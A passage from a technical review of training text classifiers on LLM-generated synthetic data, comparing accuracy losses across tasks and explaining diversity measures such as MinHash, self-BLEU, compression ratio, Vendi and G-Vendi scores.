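Style attributes alone scored higher than topic attributes alone for both models on both datasets. For DistilRoBERTa, the difference was about 0.05 on both datasets, and topic attributes scored lower than using no attributes. For Llama, it was only 0.02 on the company dataset and 0.01 on the public one. Adding topic attributes to style attributes lowered the score in three of the four cases.

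Abbasiantaeb and colleagues repeated the DistilRoBERTa experiments five times and the Llama experiments three times with different random seeds, but they report only the averages. Without the spread between runs, readers cannot tell whether Llama's small differences are more than chance. They describe the repeats as part of classifier training, so the results may still depend on one batch of dialogues per condition. All the dialogues came from one generator, and another might respond differently to the same style instructions.

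On the public set, removing mislabelled messages helped nearly as much as varying the style. Filtering out these messages from dialogues written without attributes raised Llama's macro-F1 from 0.727 to 0.745, compared with 0.746 for style attributes, and DistilRoBERTa's from 0.760 to 0.774, compared with 0.781. Varying the style helped more on the company set, where Llama reached 0.763 with style attributes and 0.725 with filtering. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of real users, who came from many regions and backgrounds.

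The results fit the idea that varied style prevents shortcuts, but there is a simpler explanation. Style attributes make the training data cover more of the ways people write, so fewer human messages are unfamiliar to the classifier. This would help even if style had never been linked to any intent. A researcher could separate the two explanations by generating two training sets with the same overall mix of styles, one with every style spread evenly across the intents and the other with a different style for each intent. If classifiers trained on the second set did much worse, the link between style and label would be responsible.

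#### Making the text look human afterwards

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues also tried changing the style after generation. They had a language model paraphrase real users' messages, then trained smaller models to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. These smaller models could then make synthetic messages look more human. One version was also given other messages by the same user so that it could imitate that person.

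On the company set, the best version raised the overlap in wording between machine rewrites and the human originals from 4.1 to 22.8 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100. Yet applying it to the synthetic training data lowered macro-F1 from 0.706 to 0.684 for Llama and from 0.652 to 0.608 for DistilRoBERTa, so looking more like human text was evidently not enough by itself to improve the classifiers. On the public set, both improved, with Llama rising from 0.727 to 0.766, a larger gain than it got from style attributes.

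One version of the rewriting also made some labels wrong by changing the intent of 7.4 percent of messages, as measured by the filtering model. The method also needs real users' messages to learn from, labelled or not, so it would not suit a company whose product has no users yet.

### Is the classifier overconfident?

Over-regularisation can make a classifier underconfident on some messages and overconfident on others. In the sarcasm example, if a message has no "Oh" but its other words favour sarcasm by 4 to 1, the correct chance of sarcasm is 79 percent. The classifier gives 62 percent, so it correctly favours sarcasm but is underconfident. If the other words count against sarcasm by 4 to 1, the correct chance is 20 percent and the classifier gives 9 percent, so it is overconfident that the message is not sarcastic.

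Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, provide the most direct evidence on confidence. They trained hundreds of classifiers for movie reviews, news topics and spam, some on human text and some on synthetic text. Both groups had similar accuracy on human test messages. The researchers then tried to tell from the predictions alone which classifiers had been trained on synthetic text.

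One method used entropy to detect whether a classifier had been trained on synthetic text. Entropy is low when a classifier puts nearly all its probability on one label and high when it spreads the probability out. The method identified a classifier as trained on synthetic text if its average entropy on human text was high, and it was right 93 percent of the time when the training data were either all human or all synthetic. Classifiers trained on synthetic text were therefore usually less certain about human text than those trained on human text. They were more confident about synthetic text, so a developer using a synthetic test set would see only the higher confidence.

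When the synthetic classifiers' training data also included human text, the entropy method was right only 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even a modest amount of human data may bring a classifier's confidence on human messages closer to normal.

A less certain classifier can still give inaccurate probabilities. Expected calibration error measures this inaccuracy by grouping predictions with similar confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct predictions, and averaging the differences. *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (2024) found that calibration error was higher in models trained on machine-generated data than in those trained on human data, and lowest in models trained on both. But these models predicted people's choices in a persuasion game, and the measure does not show whether they were too confident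 or not confident enough. *Fill In The Gaps* reports that adding targeted synthetic text to real training data reduced calibration error in text classifiers.

### Informal messages

A classifier trained on polished text should have trouble with slang, typing errors and fragments, but there is little direct evidence of this. The closest evidence comes from Bai, Kruspe and Zhu (2025), in *Generating Synthetic Oracle Datasets to Analyze Noise Impact*. They had Llama 3.3 70B write 15,222 tweets that people might have sent from particular buildings, in 45 languages, with instructions to vary the tone, length and type of user. They then trained a multilingual version of BERT to tell whether a tweet came from a commercial or a residential building.

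This classifier was 91 percent accurate on synthetic tweets. On real ones, it identified 77 percent of those from commercial buildings and 44 percent of those from residential buildings, an average of about 60 percent. Most of that drop probably comes from how the real tweets were labelled, not from their informal style. The labels came from matching tweets to nearby buildings, and many of the tweets, such as "Just posted a photo @ Baxter Hall," contain no clue to the building type. Even a classifier trained on real tweets reached only 65 percent.

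The loss from using synthetic training data is therefore about 5 percentage points, not 31. BERT beat naive Bayes by 91 percent to 84 on synthetic tweets but only by about 60 to 59 on real ones. Whatever extra patterns BERT had found in the synthetic tweets helped little on real ones.

Pulipaka's game chat data provide weaker evidence. Messages a model wrote from scratch were too generic to match the short, slang-heavy originals, so Pulipaka used paraphrases instead and never measured how well a classifier trained on the generic messages would perform. A better test would train one classifier on casual versions of a set of human messages and another on polished versions with the same labels, then compare how much accuracy each lost on the casual ones.

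## Which tasks lose accuracy and which do not

A classifier trained only on synthetic text can come within a few points of one trained on human text, or it can barely beat guessing. The travel-request classifiers did relatively well, keeping 86 to 93 percent of the accuracy they had with human data. Spam filters can keep even more, while sarcasm detectors can end up little better than guessing. An early explanation was that tasks differ in how much people disagree about the labels.

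### The subjectivity hypothesis

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, tested this idea on ten tasks. (A different Li team compared the costs of human and generated labels.) GPT-3.5 wrote 3,000 texts per label, either from instructions alone or after seeing real examples from a tenth of the human training data. The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on each synthetic set and on an equal amount of human text, then tested them on human text.

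Two studies measured how subjective each task is. In one, 54 crowd workers compared the tasks in pairs and chose the more objective one, meaning the one where clear features of the text determine the label without personal interpretation. In the other, workers labelled 50 test texts per category. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The other columns give BERT's macro-F1 out of 100.

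| Task | Agreement | Human data | Synthetic, instructions only | Synthetic, with real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.51 | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Relations between named things | 0.43 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 96.4 |
| Film reviews | 0.19 | 87.6 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| SMS spam | 0.27 | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Emotions on Reddit | 0.30 | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Irony on Twitter | 0.03 | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
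| Emotions on Twitter | 0.17 | 77.7 | 58.1 | 64.6 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 0.01 | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Sentiment of financial news | −0.03 | 83.2 | 48.2 | 70.6 |
| Humour | 0.06 | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

With instructions only, the loss averaged 5.5 points on the first four tasks, which the workers had ranked as the most objective, and 27.4 points on the other six. It averaged about 4 points on four more datasets of news and reviews, which the researchers considered fairly objective.

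The pattern also held within tasks. In eight of the ten, classifiers trained on synthetic text were more accurate on texts whose labels people agreed on than on texts whose labels they disagreed on. Classifiers trained on human text showed the same trend, but usually more weakly. Some texts are hard for any classifier, and training on synthetic data seems to make them harder to classify.

Li and colleagues suggest that the generator could not cover the range of ways people express humour or emotion. Consistent with this, the synthetic texts were more similar to one another than the human texts were, and the difference was larger on the subjective tasks.

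Real examples in the prompt cut the average loss on the six subjective tasks from 27.4 points to 10.8, so subjectivity alone does not explain the loss. On irony, the synthetic data beat the human data by 9 points. Li and colleagues think models may be good at this kind of creative writing, but they did not test the explanation. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models*, also found real examples the most useful of three remedies for sarcasm detection.

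The figures for sarcasm and humour probably overstate the effect of subjectivity. Workers agreed on these labels little more often than they would by chance, yet BERT trained on human data scored 89.9 on sarcasm and 97.0 on humour. A classifier could hardly score that well on a judgement readers disagree about, so it was probably using other cues.

In the sarcasm data, every sarcastic headline came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* and every sincere one from HuffPost, so a classifier can learn to separate them by each publication's topics and house style. A request for a sarcastic headline doesn't specify those differences, so GPT-3.5's data lacked a shortcut that was present in both the human training data and the human test data.

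The agreement figures are doubtful. Workers' agreement on whether a film review was positive or negative was only 0.19, which suggests some of them were not reading carefully.

### Taking jokes out and putting them in

A later experiment on humour avoids the problem of the two publications. *Getting Serious about Humor* (Horvitz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used *Onion* headlines that human players had made serious by changing a few words, for example by deleting "Delicious" from "Scientists Discover Delicious New Species". A classifier tested on both versions cannot rely on topic or house style to tell them apart.

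The researchers had GPT-4 do the same editing and also the reverse, turning serious headlines into satire. They then trained two classifiers on different combinations of headlines.

| Funny headlines | Serious headlines | Mistral 7B accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Onion* | Edited by people | 80.3% | 72.7% |
| *The Onion* | Edited by GPT-4 | 76.5% | 69.9% |
| Written by GPT-4 | Edited by people | 69.5% | 59.7% |
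| *The Onion* | Unrelated real news | 66.3% | 64.1% |

Training on synthetic serious headlines lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, while training on synthetic jokes lowered it by 11 to 13. The task and the test headlines were the same, so a difference in subjectivity cannot explain this gap. The difference was in the kind of text GPT-4 had to write. Removing a joke usually means replacing a surprising word with a likely one, and language models are trained to produce likely words.

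Both classifiers did worse with the data in the last row, which contains no synthetic text, than with GPT-4's edits. Well-matched synthetic examples can therefore be more useful than human examples that differ from the other class in irrelevant ways. The result also supports the suspicion that classifiers trained on *Onion* and HuffPost headlines learn something other than sarcasm.

Results are also uneven for toxic language, but synthetic data can evidently help even with this subjective task. *ToxiLab* (2024) describes earlier results on synthetic data for hate speech as mixed. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, reports that a machine-generated corpus from 2022 substantially improved detection of implicit toxicity, which human annotators find hard to identify.

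### Large losses on objective tasks

Synthetic data can also fail on tasks where people largely agree on the labels. Lago and colleagues had generators write sentences and mark each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. RoBERTa tagged human sentences with 93 percent accuracy after training on human data and 72 to 82 percent after training on synthetic data. On dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on, the score fell from 93 to between 8 and 25.

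These tasks label words instead of whole texts, which is much harder for the generator. About 28 percent of the generated parsing annotations needed structural repairs before they formed valid trees. The losses therefore probably come more from faulty labels than from style, and a stronger generator might avoid many of these errors. Grammar is hardly subjective, yet the losses were larger than on most of Li and colleagues' subjective tasks.

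Tasks with finer labels also lose more accuracy. In Li and colleagues' study, accuracy fell by only 2.8 points when classifying movie-review sentences as positive or negative. In Lago and colleagues' study, it fell by 15 to 20 points when sorting sentences from the same source into five grades. The studies used different generators and classifiers, so the comparison is loose. Still, a generator can easily write a clearly positive sentence, but a "somewhat positive" one has to fall between two boundaries that the annotators drew.

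### Where rare classes change the result

In *The Parrot Dilemma*, Møller, Dalsgaard and colleagues (2023) asked whether a social scientist who has a few labelled examples and wants more should spend money on human annotators or on a language model.

Each of the ten tasks had up to 5,000 human examples, a tenth of which were set aside as a starting set. The rest of the training set was either the remaining human examples or synthetic ones. For the synthetic version, examples of rare classes in the starting set were repeated until all classes were equally common, and GPT-4 or Llama-2 70B then wrote nine variations on each text. The table shows macro-F1 for a 110-million-parameter classifier trained on the full sets.

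| Task | Human | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Hyperbole | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Empathy | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Condescension | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Offensive language (Danish) | 0.78 | 0.57 | – |
| Intimacy | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Politeness | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Same side of an argument | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Emotions | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Social dimensions | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

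Human data gave better results than synthetic data on six tasks. Synthetic data succeeded most clearly at classifying emotions (13 classes) and social dimensions (nine classes, such as trust, conflict and respect). Some of those classes are rare, and Møller and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the extra examples the generator supplied for them. But the human examples they added kept the original class imbalance, so rebalancing the human data might have produced part of the gain without generated text. The emotion classifiers also scored too low to be of much use with any of the three training sets.

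The other two successes come from small datasets, and the one on arguments means little. The human-trained classifier for that task scored 0.346, exactly what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer if that answer were right for 9 pairs in 17, so it had probably learned nothing. The generation prompt printed for the task also includes a request for questions with a given level of intimacy, apparently copied from another task.

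Subjectivity does not predict these results well. Empathy, condescension and politeness all require judging how one person treats another, yet with GPT-4's text the change ranged from a loss of 0.11 to a gain of 0.07. The largest loss was on offensive language in Danish, which combines a smaller language with content that developers train models to avoid. Llama-2 could not produce any of this text.

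### Better as generators than as classifiers

A developer with a large language model could skip the training data and have the model classify each message directly. Synthetic data is then worthwhile only if a small classifier trained on it does as well as the generator, or nearly as well at a lower cost. This standard is easier to meet than matching human data, and some of the most favourable results for synthetic data come from this comparison.

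*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in 11 languages, including English, German, Welsh, Telugu and Swahili. The tasks were sentiment (two labels), topic (seven) and intent (ten), plus sarcasm in English only. Given ten real examples per label, Llama-3 70B generated 200 texts per label, or 100 for sarcasm. The researchers used these texts to fine-tune XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, and to train or prompt three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They ran each experiment 20 times.

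On average across sentiment, topic and intent tasks, the small models outperformed the generator after training on about 50 synthetic texts. XLM-RoBERTa needed 100 to 150 to do so consistently in English and German. When trained on all the synthetic data, it outperformed the generator by 13 percentage points in the five languages with the fewest resources, but by only 5 or 6 in English and German.

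The averages hide large differences between tasks:

- On intent, the small models overtook the generator with as few as 10 texts and finished up to 40 points ahead.
- On topic, they gained up to 5 points in the less-resourced languages but did not overtake it in English and German.
- On sentiment, XLM-RoBERTa never overtook it. With all 400 texts it nearly caught up in the least-resourced languages and was still 5 points behind in English and German.
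- On English sarcasm, XLM-RoBERTa beat the generator by 12 points of macro-F1, though human data gave up to 4 points more.

The small models' lead over the generator on intent may be partly due to how the researchers used the generator as a classifier. It received no examples, whereas the small models learned from texts based on ten real examples per label. Its prompt for the intent task also asked for the "topic" of the sentence. A better prompt or a newer model would probably have raised the accuracy that the small models had to beat.

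Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, found a similar pattern across 32 datasets in eight languages. They combined texts from GPT-4 and two small open models. Classifiers trained on the mixture matched or beat the open models' direct answers on every task except sentiment. They beat GPT-4's direct answers on one task, sorting voice commands into 18 subject areas.

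Sentiment is an exception because large models are already so good at it. In Vajjala and Shimangaud's data, GPT-4's direct answers beat even a classifier trained on human examples. Synthetic reviews still work as training data, and in Li and colleagues' experiments they lowered accuracy by only about 6 points.

Møller and colleagues' results give less support to the idea that models are better as generators. GPT-4's direct answers scored higher than the classifier trained on its text in seven of ten tasks, though sometimes only slightly. All but one of those tasks were in English, where Pecher and colleagues also found the smallest gains. Computing time may still favour the small classifier. In Pecher and colleagues' tests, a full run took 15 hours with the generator and 10 minutes with XLM-RoBERTa, including its training.

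### How much human data there is to beat

Pecher and colleagues found human and synthetic text about equally useful for fine-tuning with up to about 100 examples. Beyond that, human examples kept improving the classifier, while synthetic ones helped less and less. With 400 examples, classifiers trained on human data scored up to 5 points higher in English and German and up to 10 points higher in the other languages. They attribute this gap to the limited variety of the synthetic texts, though they had not tried to make the generator's output more varied.

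Synthetic data compares better with human data when the human dataset is small. Vajjala and Shimangaud found that classifiers trained on synthetic data matched those trained on human data at sorting Bible sentences into categories such as faith, sin and grace. These categories seem subjective, but there were only 860 human training sentences per language, compared with 1,800 synthetic ones.

Li and colleagues also trained BERT on only the tenth of the human data from which they had drawn examples for the prompt. On seven of the ten tasks, this sample alone produced a better classifier than the synthetic text did. The sample's size varied widely by task. For humour, it contained 16,000 texts, compared with 6,000 synthetic ones. For irony, it contained fewer than 300, and the classifier trained on synthetic text scored 14 points higher. Training on both the sample and the synthetic text gave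 better results than the sample alone on five tasks and was at most 1.5 points worse on the others.

### Varying the diversity and the share

If limited variety is the problem, a more varied synthetic corpus should help. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, using seven levels of diversity. Their models answered questions about long documents or completed short stories, rather than classifying text. The researchers scored them by test loss, which is lower when a model gives the human-written answer a higher probability.

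Zhu and colleagues varied the diversity of the questions by replacing some with paraphrases of others. For the stories, they changed the number of topics in the prompts. They measured diversity as the share of five-token sequences that were distinct.

In the main comparison, models trained on more diverse synthetic data had a lower loss, but models trained on human data always did better. At the higher diversity levels, the generated stories were more diverse than the human ones and still gave worse results. The generated stories were also much further from the human distribution than the generated questions were, with a KL divergence (zero for identical distributions) of 2.5 to 3.0, compared with about 0.01 for the questions.

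The effect of mixing depended on whether synthetic text replaced human text or added to it. When the total size stayed fixed, replacing even 10 percent of the human data raised the loss on both tasks, and replacing more raised it further. When the researchers instead kept about 2,000 human examples and added synthetic ones, added questions helped, although the 1-billion-parameter model got worse again when the synthetic share reached about 80 percent. Added stories were harmful, increasingly so as their number grew.

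Zhu and colleagues conclude that moderately diverse synthetic data helps when human data is scarce and the distribution shift is small. However, the less diverse questions were more useful additions, especially for the 1-billion-parameter model. The condition about shift is plausible but untested, because it comes from comparing two tasks that differ in many other ways. Test loss also penalises a model for not using people's wording, which a classifier never has to produce, so classifiers might tolerate more shift.

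There is less evidence on classifiers, and it does not establish a standard share of synthetic data. In Pulipaka's game-chat experiment, only a 5 percent synthetic share improved the test score. On the validation set, which developers use to choose between models, the classifier with no synthetic data did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.655 compared with 0.627. A developer choosing by that score would have left the synthetic text out.

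Whether accuracy falls can also depend on the test set. Horvitz and colleagues used GPT-4 to remove the humour from tweets in mixed English and Hindi, then added the results to a humour classifier's training data. When half the training data was synthetic, balanced accuracy on the original test set fell from 68 to 62 percent, but accuracy on humour-removed tweets checked by bilingual annotators rose from 23 to 58 percent. The classifier trained without these tweets had apparently relied on superficial signs of humour, which the original test did not reveal.

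### Weighing the explanations

Subjectivity predicts the broad ranking in Li and colleagues' study, but it cannot explain why training on GPT-4's jokes reduced accuracy so much more than training on its edits, or why synthetic part-of-speech data performed so poorly. More of the cases fit the explanation that accuracy falls when the required text differs from what the generator writes easily. News reports and voice commands are close to its usual output, while satire and Danish insults are far from it. Subjective tasks may often lose accuracy because they call for unusual or personal writing, and because it is hard to infer from a label where annotators draw the boundaries between classes.

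None of these studies tested this explanation by measuring, for a range of classification tasks, how far the text is from the generator's usual output and then predicting the accuracy loss from that distance. Without such a test, it is too easy to decide after a failure that the text must have been far from the generator's usual output.

Class rarity and the amount of human data matter mostly because they set the baseline that synthetic text has to improve on. Even stereotyped synthetic texts can improve on three human examples of a class, but they are unlikely to improve on 3,000. This may be why studies of complete human datasets tend to report losses and studies of scarce data tend to report gains.

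### Benchmarks written to order

Many benchmarks contain text that paid workers wrote for them. A worker who invents a message to match a given intent starts from the label, as a generator does. A real customer starts from a problem and may mention other things in the same message. Text written to order may therefore resemble synthetic text more than real messages do, so testing on it can understate the accuracy lost by training on synthetic data.

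There are some signs of this. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* reports that models trained on conventional dialogue datasets sometimes perform poorly on a newer one, in which people simulated service calls using features of real calls. Training on Abbasiantaeb and colleagues' synthetic data also preserved slightly more of the accuracy achieved with human data on public dialogues than on messages from a company's own users, though those datasets differ in other ways too.

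The resemblance may be growing, because workers can now use language models themselves. Møller and colleagues warn of this, and *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* cites evidence that workers who used language models on a summarisation task produced good but homogeneous text.

Benchmarks can also overstate the loss, as the *Onion* headlines probably do, when human-written training and test texts share quirks unrelated to the task. Testing on text from another source helps check for this. Lago and colleagues tested their five-grade sentiment classifiers, trained on movie reviews, on Yelp reviews of businesses. The classifier trained on human-written reviews still led by 13 to 20 points, compared with 15 to 20 on the original test, so shared quirks explain little of its advantage on this task.

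## Measuring variety within a synthetic corpus

Developers can check a synthetic corpus for homogeneity by comparing its texts with one another. These measures don't require human text, so a company can use them before its product has any users. Some measure repeated wording, as the type-token ratio does, while others compare meanings or estimate whether two texts would teach a model the same thing.

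### Repeated wording

Suppose a synthetic banking corpus contains these four messages.

| Message | Jaccard similarity to the first message | BLEU against the other three |
|---|---|---|
| my card has not arrived | – | 1.00 |
| my card has not arrived yet | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| my new card never came | 0.25 | 0 |
| how do I close my account | 0.10 | 0 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. The first two messages share five words out of six. In a near-duplicate search, the developer picks a threshold, such as 0.8, and drops one text from every pair above it.

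A corpus of 10,000 messages has almost 50 million pairs, so developers usually use MinHash to estimate each pair's Jaccard similarity, the fraction of the two texts' distinct words that appear in both. A hash function turns every word into an effectively random number, and MinHash keeps the smallest number for each text. The smallest number across both texts is equally likely to come from any of their distinct words, and it is the minimum for both only if they share that word. The chance that the two minimums match is therefore the Jaccard similarity.

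With 128 hash functions, the share of matching minima estimates a similarity of 0.8 to within about 0.035. To avoid comparing every pair, the developer can split each text's 128 minima into 16 groups of eight and compare only texts that match on all eight minima in at least one group. This selects 95 percent of pairs with a similarity of 0.8 and 0.1 percent of pairs with a similarity of 0.3.

Near-duplicate search finds copies but not paraphrases. The third message means the same as the first, yet their similarity is only 0.25. The search also misses a mild resemblance across the whole corpus. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) compares the content words of generated poems and reports average Jaccard similarities between 0.08 for couplets and 0.16 for haiku. A filter set at 0.8 would remove hardly any of these poems. Still, poems by the same generator in the same form shared more words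 than poems by different generators or in different forms.

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a corpus divided by the total number. The four messages contain 18 two-word sequences, of which 14 are different, so distinct-2 is 0.78. The score drops when a generator keeps using the same phrases, even if no two messages are near-duplicates. But words drawn at random from a large dictionary would score close to 1, so a high score doesn't show that the text makes sense. Like the type-token ratio, distinct-n falls as a corpus grows.

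BLEU measures how much of a text's wording also appears in a set of reference texts. It multiplies the shares of the text's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that occur in the references and takes the fourth root, with a penalty if the text is shorter than the references. For the second message, the shares are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, which gives 0.76. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) describes self-BLEU as the average score when each text is scored against all the others. A higher self-BLEU means more repetition, and here it is 0.44.

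Self-BLEU puts more weight on long shared phrases than distinct-2 does, but it is no better at detecting paraphrase. The third message scores zero, like the unrelated question about closing an account, because it shares no two-word sequence with the rest. A larger corpus also raises the score because it provides more references to match. Self-BLEU is also slow to compute. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which introduces a software package for these measures, estimates that self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take 48 to 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions.

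Measuring compression is much faster. The compression ratio is the size of the corpus as a single file divided by its size after compression with gzip, so a repetitive corpus has a high ratio. In some papers, including *SPA* (2026), which is about teaching models new facts from rewritten articles, a repetitive corpus has a low ratio instead, so developers should check the definition before comparing published figures.

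The package's creators calculated the ratio for several sets of instructions used to train language models. Unnatural Instructions, which a language model mostly wrote, had a ratio of 4.19, compared with 2.89 for Open Assistant, which volunteers wrote. The gap widened when they controlled for text length, with ratios of 6.04 and 2.37.

Gzip replaces a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier copy, but only if that copy lies within the previous 32,768 bytes, or about 550 messages of 60 characters. Two identical messages a thousand places apart therefore do not lower the compressed size, and sorting the file by intent can raise the compression ratio without changing a single message.

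A variant replaces every word with its part of speech before compressing the text. "My card has not arrived" and "Your parcel has not left" then become identical, which reveals when a generator reuses the same sentence pattern with different words.

### How length distorts these scores

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* also shows how badly text length can distort diversity scores. The researchers compared 500 news articles with summaries of them by journalists and by six models from 2023 or earlier. They scored each set of texts by adding up distinct-1 to distinct-4, for a maximum of 4. The human-written articles scored 2.64, lower than every model's summaries, which ranged from 2.67 to 3.12. But the articles averaged 452 words, while the models' summaries averaged between 55 and 133.

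The researchers then cut every summary of an article to the length of the shortest one. The journalists' summaries now had a compression ratio of 2.19, compared with 2.29 to 2.96 for the models'. When parts of speech replaced the words, the ratio was 5.18 for the journalists and 5.38 to 5.63 for the models, so the models' grammar was more repetitive even at equal length.

The drawback of cutting texts is that it keeps only their openings. Llama-2's compression ratio rose from 2.54 to 2.96 after the cut, making it the most repetitive of the six models. This may be because Llama-2 began many summaries with the same stock phrase, which then made up more of the text. A model that repeated itself in its closing sentences would have benefited from the same cut.

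### Repeated meaning

Sentence encoders can detect the paraphrases that these measures miss. An encoder assigns each text a vector, called an embedding, and a good encoder would put "my card has not arrived" close to "my new card never came". The developer computes the cosine similarity for every pair of embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The mean embedding similarity is the average over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs in a corpus of n texts.

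Mean pairwise similarity does not show how similarity is distributed among the texts. If four texts form two pairs of identical texts, and the pairs have nothing in common, the mean is 1/3. The mean is also 1/3 if all four texts are different and every pair has a similarity of 1/3, so a collection with two distinct texts can have the same mean as one with four.

The Vendi score separates these cases. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. The calculation starts from a matrix K that holds the similarity of every pair of texts, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing K by the number of texts, n, gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ are never negative and add up to 1. Each eigenvalue is the share of the collection that lies along one independent direction of similarity. The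 score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Terms with λᵢ = 0 count as zero. The score is n if all n texts are completely different and 1 if they are all identical. With four texts, if every pair has the same similarity s, one eigenvalue is (1 + 3s)/4 and the other three are (1 − s)/4.

| Four texts | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Mean similarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
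| All completely different | 0.25 four times | 0 | 4 |
| Every pair at similarity 1/3 | 0.5 once, 0.167 three times | 0.33 | 3.46 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.5 twice, 0 twice | 0.33 | 2 |
| Every pair at similarity 0.9 | 0.925 once, 0.025 three times | 0.9 | 1.42 |

In the last row, the entropy is 0.925 × 0.078 + 3 × 0.025 × 3.689 = 0.349, and its exponential is 1.42, so the four close paraphrases count as fewer than one and a half different texts.

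Computing the eigenvalues of an n × n matrix takes time proportional to n³, which is too slow for a large corpus. When the similarities come from embeddings with d numbers each, a d × d matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues. For 10,000 messages and a common encoder with 384 numbers per text, the calculation takes seconds with this smaller matrix.

The Vendi score falls only slightly when a corpus loses its tail of rare cases. Suppose a corpus contains 20 messages about each of 50 common problems and one message about each of 10 rare ones. If messages about the same problem count as identical and all others as completely different, the score is 52.0. Removing the rare messages lowers it to 50, a drop of 4 percent, even though a sixth of the problems are gone.

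Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and varied one property at a time, raising the number of topics, the evenness of their sizes or the distance between them in five steps. They then checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. The Vendi score had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the correct order. The best measure, Graph Entropy, which links the texts into a network and measures its structure, reached 0.88. Several alternatives beat mean pairwise distance on all three properties, and the researchers advise against using this measure, which carries the same information as mean similarity.

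The encoder also affected the results. Mean pairwise distance was weak at detecting both the number and the evenness of topics with one encoder, reasonable at both with another, and strong only on evenness with a third. With an encoder trained to represent style, the measures could no longer track variety in topic. A developer worried about uniform style would need such an encoder, but the benchmark varied only topics, so it didn't measure how well a style encoder detects variety in style.

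### Gradients instead of embeddings

Two messages can differ in topic and still give a classifier the same lesson. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, designed G-Vendi to measure variety in what the examples teach. It replaces each text's embedding with a gradient, which describes how training on that example would change a model's parameters. For an input x with answer y, the gradient of the training loss is

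g(x, y) = −∇ log P(y | x)

where P is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Training on one example lowers the loss on another by an amount roughly proportional to the dot product of their gradients. Examples with similar gradients are therefore partly redundant.

Jung and colleagues computed the gradients with a small ready-made model of 0.5 billion parameters. They scaled each gradient to length 1 and compressed it to 1,024 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the dot products. The dot products of the compressed gradients fill the matrix K, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for the Vendi score.

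They then trained more than 300 models on subsets of machine-written data and tested them on unfamiliar benchmarks. Among subsets of equal size, the rank correlation between G-Vendi and accuracy was about 0.89 for natural language inference, compared with 0.84 for an embedding-based Vendi score. For mathematics, the figures were 0.90 and 0.75.

A further experiment shows why the two scores can rank datasets differently. The researchers generated one set of mathematics problems from 10,000 example problems and 100 personas (short descriptions of imaginary people), and another from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. The first set had more kinds of reasoning, and the second had more topics and phrasings. Models trained on 10,000 problems from the first set scored 54.8 on the unfamiliar tests, while those trained on 10,000 from the second scored 38.2. G-Vendi was higher for the first set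 (63.2 against 51.9), but the embedding-based score was slightly higher for the second (24.5 against 22.0).

All the data in the main experiment came from the same generator and procedure. Jung and colleagues warn that G-Vendi alone cannot rank datasets from completely different sources, because the correlation appeared only after they controlled for quality. Wrong labels are one likely problem, since a mislabelled message can have an unusual gradient, which the score would count as variety.

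Abbasiantaeb and colleagues calculated G-Vendi for the synthetic dialogues they had generated to match the company's travel chatbot, using DistilRoBERTa to compute the gradients. The table shows the G-Vendi scores alongside the macro-F1 of DistilRoBERTa classifiers trained on the unfiltered dialogues.

| Attributes in the prompt | G-Vendi | DistilRoBERTa macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.21 | 0.652 |
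| Topic only | 9.36 | 0.624 |
| Style only | 9.46 | 0.678 |
| Topic and style | 9.54 | 0.685 |

The data with the highest G-Vendi score also produced the best classifier, which the researchers cite in support of their method. But G-Vendi ranked the topic-only data above the data with no attributes, while the classifier performed better when trained on the data with no attributes. The Llama classifier performed better with the topic-only data, matching G-Vendi's ranking of that pair, but it did best with style attributes alone and third best with both attributes.

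Four datasets are too few to establish much, since a random order would, one time in six, match the G-Vendi order at least as well as DistilRoBERTa's did. The highest and lowest scores also differ by less than 4 percent. Because the data have 11 intents, an effective number between 9 and 10 may mostly reflect differences between intents rather than variety in style or topic.

### Variety within one kind of request

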